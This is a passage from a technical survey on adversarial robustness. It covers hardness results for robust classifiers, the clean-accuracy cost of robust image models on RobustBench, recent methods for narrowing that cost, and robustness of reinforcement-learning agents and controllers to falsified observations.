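parameters. For MNIST, with k about 10, d = 784 and the measured r of 0.37, this expression is less than 1, so it excludes no network at all. The size that they proved sufficient is still astronomical. The theory therefore says almost nothing about how large a robust network for MNIST must be. The sufficient size also assumes that the adversary stays on the surface, while an attack on pixels can leave it.

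### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Even if a compact robust classifier exists, finding it may take too long. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed to identify a robust classifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^1000 candidates, a few thousand examples might be enough, but nobody could test every candidate.

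The same paper constructs a task in which an ordinary linear classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard for statistical query algorithms to learn. This large class of algorithms uses the data only through averages, as gradient descent does. Learning a robust classifier takes exponentially many averages, even if each is extremely precise.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Its task uses a number N, the product of two secret primes. Starting from a square modulo N, a generator repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square and records whether each result is odd or even. For example, with N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a start of 4, the next numbers are 9, 25 and 16, so the generator records odd, odd, even.

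Inputs in one class contain a random starting value followed by the generator's bits, and inputs in the other contain only random bits. A classifier that has the factors of N can recompute the bits from the starting value and check them. When those prime factors are large, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the classes apart without them. The construction assumes that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing its factors (the quadratic residuosity assumption).

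Finally, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label. Any learner can read it and get perfect clean accuracy, but an adversary can erase it with a small change. After that change, an efficient learner does little better than chance, although a classifier that knows the factors would still succeed. Developers limited to efficient learning algorithms therefore can't gain useful robustness here by giving up clean accuracy.

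*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, found a gap in this construction. If the adversary also flips some bits of the string, the classifier has to guess which ones before it can check the rest. With 1,000 bits, three flips leave about 170 million possibilities to try, and 50 flips leave about 10^85. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a small, fixed number of flips. The researchers closed the gap with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the classifier can recover the original string. Their version tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits.

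That version also needs a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them. In another of their tasks, the learner can learn to generate new examples of both classes but not to classify them robustly. This result assumes that it is hard to solve certain systems of equations containing random errors, a problem known as learning parity with noise or, in a related form, learning with errors.

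Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists but none runs efficiently. The basic version needs no cryptographic assumption because, like Nakkiran's lookup table, it relies on functions that are provably hard to compute on typical inputs.

### Do recent attacks on cryptography matter?

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the United States' new post-quantum standards were not among them. If the weaknesses led to an efficient method of factoring, the task based on secret primes would no longer be hard. A faster method that still took exponential time would not invalidate the theorem.

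A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on problems such as learning with errors. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". That makes it irrelevant to anyone training a classifier today, but it could still matter to the theorem, which concerns how running time grows with problem size, not whether anyone could build the machine.

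The result based on one-way functions rests on a much safer assumption. If any encryption system of the usual kinds is secure, then one-way functions exist and the result holds. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, since that would also prove that P and NP are different, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The theorem of Li and colleagues and the lookup-table task don't depend on such assumptions, because their proofs rely only on counting functions.

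### How natural are these tasks?

Most of the hard tasks are built the same way. One cue reveals the label but is easy to erase, and the only other way to find the label is through a random table or a secret code. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers do use weak cues that an attack can reverse, so that part of the design is realistic. Having only a table or code as the alternative is unrealistic, because a photographed cat still has a recognisable shape after a small change to its pixels, and people can use that shape to identify it.

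Degwekar and colleagues give a more formal reason to doubt that natural tasks are like this. They proved that any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, in their sense, can be turned into a one-way function. Under some further conditions, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets. They would be very surprised if classifying images provided a new basis for cryptography, and they suggest that efficient methods for natural tasks probably exist but haven't been found yet.

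Their definition of "hard to learn" is strict, however. It requires a single efficient adversary that reduces every efficient learner to chance. CIFAR-10 classification doesn't meet this definition at the usual perturbation budget, because adversarially trained networks do far better under attack than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This is strong evidence against the extreme form of computational hardness for these images. A milder form could still be true, in which efficient learners can reach, say, 70% robust accuracy but not 90%, but the cryptographic argument doesn't cover that case.

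It is more plausible that robust models need to be moderately larger than that they need to be exponentially larger or are cryptographically hard to find. This fits the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and developers can meet a size requirement that grows in proportion to nd or n√d by spending more on computing.

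## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers lose?

The robust image classifiers published so far label fewer clean images correctly than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The average loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. These figures come from Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026), which compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust classifiers with AutoAttack.

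The leaderboard has four tests. Three use an ℓ∞ budget: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is a weaker threat. The average losses, in percentage points, are:

| Test | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss with exact matches only |
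|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures and some were trained on huge external image datasets. On ImageNet, matching the architecture cuts the apparent loss by about half. Bunzel also excluded ordinary models flagged as using extra data. This didn't change the best score on any test, but Bunzel warns that the flag may be unreliable.

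The matched comparisons are also inexact. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of the same architecture and used a related one. For example, WideResNet-70-16, which is common among robust models, is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher, so the real loss may be larger. Training data is not matched either. About a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tests used additional data, which also improves ordinary networks.

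Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither result is good evidence that the model became robust without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result depends on a substitute baseline, and among exact matches on that test, the best robust model is 0.84 points behind its baseline. (The paper's figures also include a third model, 0.17 points ahead of a substitute baseline.) The ImageNet match is exact, but many of the ImageNet baselines used original training recipes that developers have since improved, and those improvements could easily account for 0.39 points.

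### The most robust models lose less

On each test, the ten most robust models lose less clean accuracy on average than the full set of robust models in the table. Compared with the best ordinary model, they lose an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Compared with the median ordinary model without extra data, they lose 5.1, 4.9, 15.1 and 4.6 points respectively.

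The most robust models do not have the lowest clean accuracy, because some combination of better methods, larger networks and more data has improved both robustness and clean accuracy. Developers are therefore not all choosing points on the same fixed trade-off. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best score for an ordinary model rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. The leaderboard has no robust models from after 2024, so the gap may have narrowed further since.

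One good model can put an upper limit on how much clean accuracy must be lost to gain robustness, though gaps between trained models can't prove that a better classifier is impossible. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. No classifier can exceed 100% clean accuracy, so requiring 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowers the best possible clean accuracy by at most 6.4 points, provided that AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is about right. The forced loss could be zero. On ImageNet, the most robust model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, so the same argument gives a limit of 21 points, which is too loose to be very useful.

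### Networks that fit but do not generalise

Besides its separation proof, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) compares six training methods, which gives some idea of where the accuracy is lost.

They measured how steeply each network's output changed around the test images. For each image, they searched within the budget for the largest change in output relative to the change in input, then averaged the results. A low figure means a smooth function. Four of the methods gave these results on CIFAR-10:

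| Training method | Steepness | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 29 | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

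Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all produced smooth functions, but smoothness alone wasn't enough for high robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes directly, produced a network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but with half the robust accuracy.

The adversarially trained network did very well on its training images, both clean and attacked, so it was large enough to fit them robustly. But its clean accuracy fell by 16 points from training to test images, compared with 6 for the ordinary network, and its robust accuracy fell by 50 points. Schmidt and colleagues had seen a similar drop in robust accuracy, and this one again suggests too little training data or poor use of it.

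On MNIST, the larger of two networks lost no clean accuracy, reaching 99.6% with the strongest TRADES setting and 99.5% with ordinary training. The same setting lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%, which suggests that a network can be too small to be both robust and fully accurate.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout. On the house-number images of SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Robust self-training with dropout reached 95.2% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points below an ordinary network with dropout. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it improved both accuracies for TRADES but slightly reduced the robust accuracy of the other two robust methods and made their networks less smooth. The best robust network on CIFAR-10 still had 7 points lower clean accuracy than an ordinary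 network. The experiments show that poor generalisation caused part of the accuracy loss, but they don't show that better generalisation would eliminate the rest. All these robust accuracies were measured with a 10-step attack and are probably too high.

### How far would scale go?

Larger networks and more data have helped since then. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They fitted the results with a formula for the loss that the network is trained to reduce:

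$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula helped show that earlier developers had used computing power inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% less training computation by choosing better sizes for the network and training set. With more computation, they raised the record from 71% to 74%, using 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

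They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. Just reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. This extrapolates the trend about a billionfold, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But it's decent evidence that scaling up the methods of 2024 would not be enough to close the gap.

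That ceiling matches the human level in Bartoldson and colleagues' study of attacked images that no longer fit their labels. The 74% model was therefore about 16 points below people, compared with 26 points below a perfect score. The paper cites earlier work in which people were fooled more easily by changes designed to fool robust networks. If that holds generally, mislabeled images will make up a growing share of the "errors" on this benchmark as models improve.

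The 90% ceiling applies to robust accuracy. A classifier could in principle reach it without losing any clean accuracy, so this prediction doesn't show whether robustness requires such a loss.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports similarly slow gains. On average, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by about 13.4%, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3.2%. Some models trained on carefully selected images withstood attacks better than models trained on much larger, less selective collections. The study used image corruptions and attacks that had no access to the network's inner workings, so its figures do not apply to the worst-case budgets on RobustBench.

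### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

It is possible to recover some clean accuracy without retraining anything. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an ordinary network with a robust one by averaging their outputs:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

Each p is a list of probabilities for the classes, and α is at least one half. The method first changes the ordinary network's list to give 100% to its most probable class. The robust network can then change the final prediction only if it is confident enough. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

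Suppose α is 0.8 and the picture shows a cat. On the clean picture, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, while the ordinary network classifies it as "cat". The mixture gives "cat" 52% and "dog" 40%, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake. An attack then makes the ordinary network classify the picture as "dog", but the robust network still gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%. The mixture remains correct, with "cat" at 56% and "dog" at 36%. MixedNUTS also adjusts the robust network's scores to widen the difference between its confident and unconfident answers.

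On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.9 points higher clean accuracy than the best single robust network at the time, and only 0.9 points lower robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested it with both AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the mixture, which makes the result more credible. However, the mixture has to run two networks on every image, and some of the gain may come from the ordinary network's larger training set. Still, robustness clearly didn't require losing most of those 7.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, so requiring about 70% robust accuracy there lowers the achievable clean accuracy by at most 4.8 points.

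In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied boundary images, which the network labels correctly but which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it mislabel. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the final robust accuracy, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. So part of the drop in clean accuracy from standard adversarial training appears to bring no gain in robustness.

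Their method uses weaker attacks on boundary images and adds a second training goal. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it differently, then attacks both copies and blends the results. The second goal is for the network's output for this blend to match the blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to let the network's internal response change gradually as the picture changes, instead of forcing the network to treat every attacked version alike.

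Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied the images that networks get wrong most often during training. They found that adversarially trained networks merely memorise these images. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images labelled nearly all of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them got almost none right.

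In another test, they trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 19.9% and a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The hard images evidently contain clues that help clean accuracy but that an attack can reverse, much like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Leaving these images out of the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

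Lee and colleagues therefore kept the hard images but softened their labels. For a difficult picture of a cat, their method sets the target probability for "cat" somewhat below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes, using lower targets for harder images.

CIFAR-100 allows a rough comparison of these approaches:

| Method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
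|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two networks (Bai and colleagues) | 75.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 41.8% |
| Robust Alignment, added to adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| Softened labels, added to adversarial training (Lee and colleagues) | 62.9% | 63.0% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Softened labels, added to TRADES (Lee and colleagues) | 60.8% | 63.3% | 28.1% | 29.7% |

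The starting points differ because the networks and training data differ, and because Lee and colleagues used a variant of AutoAttack. Both training methods improved clean and robust accuracy here, so the earlier networks had not reached the best possible trade-off. But the gains in clean accuracy, at most 2.5 points, are small next to the average CIFAR-100 losses of 14 to 17.5 points in VanillaBench. With a larger network, Robust Alignment left clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 practically unchanged and raised robust accuracy by only about half a point. When Lee and colleagues added softened labels to a method that already used extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose by only about half a point, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

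### Why the best networks are still fragile

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the fragility that remains. They looked at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that no camera would produce. To sample this set for "cat", they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as a cat with that level of confidence.

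They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ_j is the amount of variation along direction j. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension d of about 10. For an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the set of images it confidently classifies as cats has a d of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies vastly more inputs as cats than a person would, and nearly all of the sampled ones look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. The set extends in almost every direction, so it passes close to almost every picture,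 and a small change is enough to make the network confidently classify a dog as a cat.

They tested this on 18 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that were further from random noise. But even the most robust networks had a d of about 250, some 25 times that of real photographs. Samples began to look like recognisable animals only for a few classes with unusually low dimensions, such as dogs, deer and horses in one highly robust network.

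The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the fragility. Part of the correlation may come from the fixed 90% threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they label a test image correctly, so the threshold selects a more exceptional set of inputs for them than for ordinary networks. The paper's mathematical model is also only suggestive. It treats a class as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. As the number of dimensions rises to the maximum, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. A budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so even the closest ellipsoids in the model would usually be out of the attacker's reach.

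Even if the explanation is right, it concerns fragility more than lost accuracy. The ordinary network labels an enormous set of images as cats, but its clean accuracy is excellent because clean test images never come from most of that set. A robust network has to exclude much more of the set, and none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to do so. Developers could try training a network this way, but nobody yet knows how much clean accuracy it would lose.

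Making networks generally more like human vision may not make them much more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks, including tests of how closely the models match human vision. On average, models that matched it more closely were only slightly more robust under AutoAttack. This suggests that only particular kinds of similarity to human vision help. It doesn't contradict the result of Salvatore and colleagues, because Hoak, Li and McDaniel did not measure the dimension of the networks' classes.

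## Must an agent give up reward to withstand falsified observations?

An agent may have to give up reward if an adversary can make situations that need different actions look alike, but not if every false observation still leads it to the right action. An agent's mistakes can also build up, unlike a classifier's. Mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next, but a robot that turns the wrong way is in a worse position when the next reading arrives.

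In the simplest version of the problem, the agent has no safety constraint and only has to earn some minimum reward under the worst attack.

### Acting on false observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues described this problem as a state-adversarial decision process. It takes an ordinary sequential task and adds, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent there, usually everything within a budget ε of s. As in the GPS example, the adversary doesn't change the true state. A discount factor γ, just below 1, sets how much less later rewards count.

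In 2006, Xu and Mannor studied the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance in decision processes. In their work, the rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain, but nobody falsifies the agent's observations.

If the agent's policy π is fixed, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary decision process. The adversary's actions are the observations it shows, and its reward is the agent's loss. The policy's value under the worst attack satisfies

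$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

One can compute Ṽ by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Choosing the best policy is harder because the worst adversary changes with the policy.

### When any state can look like any other

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Moving earns a reward of 1 only in state 1, and staying earns 1 only in states 2 and 3. (The transitions printed in the paper contradict its results, but the ones given here fit.) With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The ordinary optimal policy achieves this by moving in state 1 and staying in states 2 and 3.

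An adversary that can show the agent any state as any other can cut the policy's total reward from 100 to 0. In state 1, it shows state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3, it shows state 1, so the agent moves on and again earns nothing.

Here are the totals for several policies, starting from states 1, 2 and 3:

| Policy | Without an attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
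| Ordinary optimal policy | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Move 20% of the time when shown state 1, otherwise 5% | 84, 88, 86 | 29, 34, 31 |
| Move 10% of the time, whatever the observation | 61, 66, 63 | 61, 66, 63 |
| Flip a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |

Randomness can help, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip from every state. An ordinary decision process, by contrast, always has an optimal deterministic policy. Moving 10% of the time, an option the paper doesn't consider, does better than the coin flip from every starting state.

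No policy is best from all three states. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack, the agent must stay no matter which state it is shown, because if it sometimes moved when shown state 1, the adversary would show it state 1. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where the coin flip earns 50.

A developer who knows how likely each starting state is can get around this by comparing expected totals. The loss of reward is a more serious problem. Only the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 from every state without an attack, and it earns nothing under attack. Any agent that can earn something from every state under attack must therefore give up some reward when there is no attack.

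### How much an attack can take

An attack works only by changing what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the reward that a policy π loses under attack:

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

V_π is the policy's value without an attack, and R_max is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. D_TV is the total variation distance, the most that a false observation can change the probability of any set of actions. This distance is zero for the coin flip, so the bound correctly gives a loss of zero.

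The bound is otherwise very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no agent can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For the policy that moves 20% or 5% of the time, the bound is nearly 3,000, but the actual loss is at most 56.

It also covers only the damage an attack does, so it is zero for an agent that always moves, even though that agent earns only about 33.

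The bound did lead to a useful training method, which penalises an agent for acting very differently on neighbouring observations. In a simulated task where a humanoid figure learns to walk, an ordinary agent earned a reward of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. The agent trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest. Results on other tasks were mixed. One version of the method lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30 on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road.

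### When the best action never changes

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later gave a condition under which an agent can be robust without giving up reward. The condition, called the consistency assumption, is that all states within ε of each other have the same best actions. The best actions in state s are those that maximize Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The paper proves that under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one.

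The main idea of the proof is that the ordinary policy still picks a best action when the true state is s and the adversary shows s′. The policy picks an action that is best in s′, and by assumption that action is also best in s, so the agent earns its full reward despite the attack. No other policy can earn more, because acting on false observations amounts to following some other policy on the true states, and none of those beats the optimum.

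Ordinary agents are trained toward this same optimal policy, so it is puzzling that they are so fragile. Li and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training makes the average error in an agent's learned values of Q* small, but a small average error can still leave every state open to attack.

The proof uses an agent on a line from −1 to 1. At position s, stepping right earns s and stepping left earns −s, so the agent should always move away from zero. Suppose its learned values are exact except in many thin slivers of the line, where the wrong action looks better. If the slivers are thin enough, the average error is tiny and the agent almost never chooses the wrong action when its observations are accurate. But if the slivers are less than ε apart, the adversary can always shift the agent's observed position into one.

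A small maximum error rules this out. The right action's value exceeds the wrong one's by more than 2|s|. If no learned value is off by more than δ, the agent can rank the wrong action higher only when s is within δ of zero. An attack can then succeed only when s is within ε + δ of zero. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, attacks can succeed on at most 6% of the line instead of all of it.

### Four Atari games

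Li and colleagues built a training method, CAR-DQN, on this idea. Ordinary training compares the predicted value of an action with a target, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next frame. CAR-DQN searches the altered frames within the budget for the one whose prediction is furthest from the target, trains on that error, and gives more weight to the largest errors in each batch. The search only approximates the maximum error, which nobody can compute exactly for a game like this.

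They tested three kinds of error at a budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one shade of grey. The table gives the average score without an attack, followed by the lower of the scores under two attacks:

| Game | Average error | Squared error | Maximum error (CAR-DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0, −21.0 | 21.0, −21.0 | 21.0, 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9, 0.0 | 21.8, 21.7 | 33.3, 33.2 |
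| Bank Heist | 1,325.5, 0.0 | 1,314.5, 18.5 | 1,356.0, 1,356.5 |
| Road Runner | 43,795, 0 | 30,620, 0 | 49,500, 48,050 |

Under attack, the agents trained on average error collapsed in every game, while CAR-DQN lost almost nothing. Without an attack, CAR-DQN scored lower than ordinary training only on Freeway, by 0.6 points. Another version of CAR-DQN scored 34.0 on Freeway without an attack and 33.7 under attack. So the training method, rather than the game, probably caused the earlier drop from 34 to 30.

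The robust agents started from an ordinary agent that had trained for 6 million steps, and they trained for 4.5 million more. The extra training may explain some of the improvement on Road Runner. Most of the scores measured under attack are upper estimates.

The evidence is stronger for Pong, where one of the 2020 agents gave up no reward for robustness in the test games. It got the maximum score of 21, and Zhang and colleagues proved for every frame that no change within the budget would alter its action.

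*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents that learn a policy directly and to simulated robots. It also replaced the consistency assumption with a new definition of the adversary, who may show the agent only states with the same best actions as the true state. The theorem still holds, but only if real attackers stay within that limit. Li and colleagues consider the difference from an unrestricted adversary negligible in complex tasks.

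### What the assumption requires

There is reason to doubt this for robots. The following argument is not in either paper, but it needs only their definitions.

If an agent's state can change gradually from any value to any other, as a position in a room can, then any two states are connected by a series of steps shorter than ε. Under the consistency assumption, the best actions stay the same at each step, so they are the same in both states. A single action is then best everywhere, and the agent doesn't need to observe its surroundings.

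The assumption can therefore hold in an interesting task only if states that need different actions are more than ε apart. This condition is the counterpart of r-separation for classifiers. The states must be more than 2ε apart if the adversary can show observations that no real state would produce, because one such observation could be within ε of two real states.

Atari games plausibly have gaps like this. When a ball moves by one pixel, some pixels usually change by many shades of grey, and the adversary can change each pixel by only one shade. The good results on these games are therefore unsurprising, but they are weak evidence about a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

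For such a robot, the best action normally switches where two actions have equal values. That condition is one equation, so in a space with d dimensions its solutions usually form a surface with d − 1 dimensions, like a line in a plane. The states within ε of this surface are exposed to attack, and they form a band about 2ε wide.

Li and colleagues give a much smaller estimate, of order ε^d, based on a result that assumes only finitely many states have tied best actions. In two or more dimensions, a path between two regions with different best actions can avoid those states. The best action would then have to switch along the path without a tie, which is impossible if the values are continuous.

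In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a flat switching surface through the middle exposes 2% of the states when ε is 0.01, while the smaller estimate gives about 10^−17 for each tied state. On the line from −1 to 1, the two estimates agree because it has only one dimension, but the consistency assumption still fails around zero. An agent with perfectly accurate values would be exposed on 5% of the line at a budget of 0.05.

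### Small bands and large losses

A narrow band may still do little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good near a tie. Suppose the value of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. An action that is best at an observation within ε of the true state is then at most 2Lε worse than the best action there. Adding this up over all future steps gives

$$\text{reward lost under attack}\;\le\;\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

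This holds for the ordinary optimal policy without the consistency assumption, and the loss shrinks to zero as the budget does. Li and colleagues show that the values are smooth in this sense whenever the rewards and transitions are. So when the budget is small enough, the ordinary optimal policy is almost as robust as any policy could be.

But the budget may have to be very small. Suppose the agent on the line takes steps of 0.01, the budget is 0.05 and γ is 0.99. Starting at 0.04, it would earn about 65 without an attack. Under attack, it earns slightly less than zero, even though the band covers only 5% of the line, because the adversary can always show it a position on the other side of zero, so it keeps turning back towards zero and never leaves the band.

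Giving the agent memory solves most of this problem. Suppose the agent keeps going in its first direction until a reading proves that it is on the wrong side of zero. If it is heading left, for example, only a reading above 0.05 proves that its true position is to the right of zero. The adversary can still make the agent start in the wrong direction, but can't make it turn around repeatedly. Starting from 0.04, the agent earns at least 60 under any attack within the budget.

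With accurate readings, this agent behaves exactly like the ordinary optimal one, so it gives up no reward to be robust. The ordinary policy failed because it used only the latest reading. This example supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to study policies that use past observations. A proof that no memoryless policy is both robust and capable doesn't rule out that an agent with memory could be both.

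### Steering a continuous system

The consistency assumption fails almost everywhere when the actions are also continuous. For example, a car's best steering angle usually changes a little with every small change in its position. Engineers often model such problems with linear-quadratic control, a standard model that lets them calculate how much reward an agent must give up to be robust.

The state x moves according to

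$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

where u is the controller's action, w is random noise and δ is a push from an adversary. The cost of each step grows with the squares of x and u, so the controller tries to keep the state near zero without acting too forcefully. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, compared the ordinary optimal controller with one designed for an adversary who pays λ for each unit of squared push. The smaller λ is, the stronger the attacks that the controller has to expect.

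In their main theorems, the adversary pushes the system itself and the controller's readings are accurate. For large enough λ, they bounded the extra cost of the robust controller on days without an attack:

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{\lambda^2}\;\le\;\text{extra cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2\,\nu}$$

σ² is the variance of the noise, and c₁ and c₂ depend on other properties of the system. ν measures how easily the controller can steer the system in the direction that is hardest to steer. η measures how far disturbances can move the system, under ordinary control, in the direction where it is most exposed. Robustness is therefore cheap if the controller can steer well in every direction, and expensive if disturbances have a large effect.

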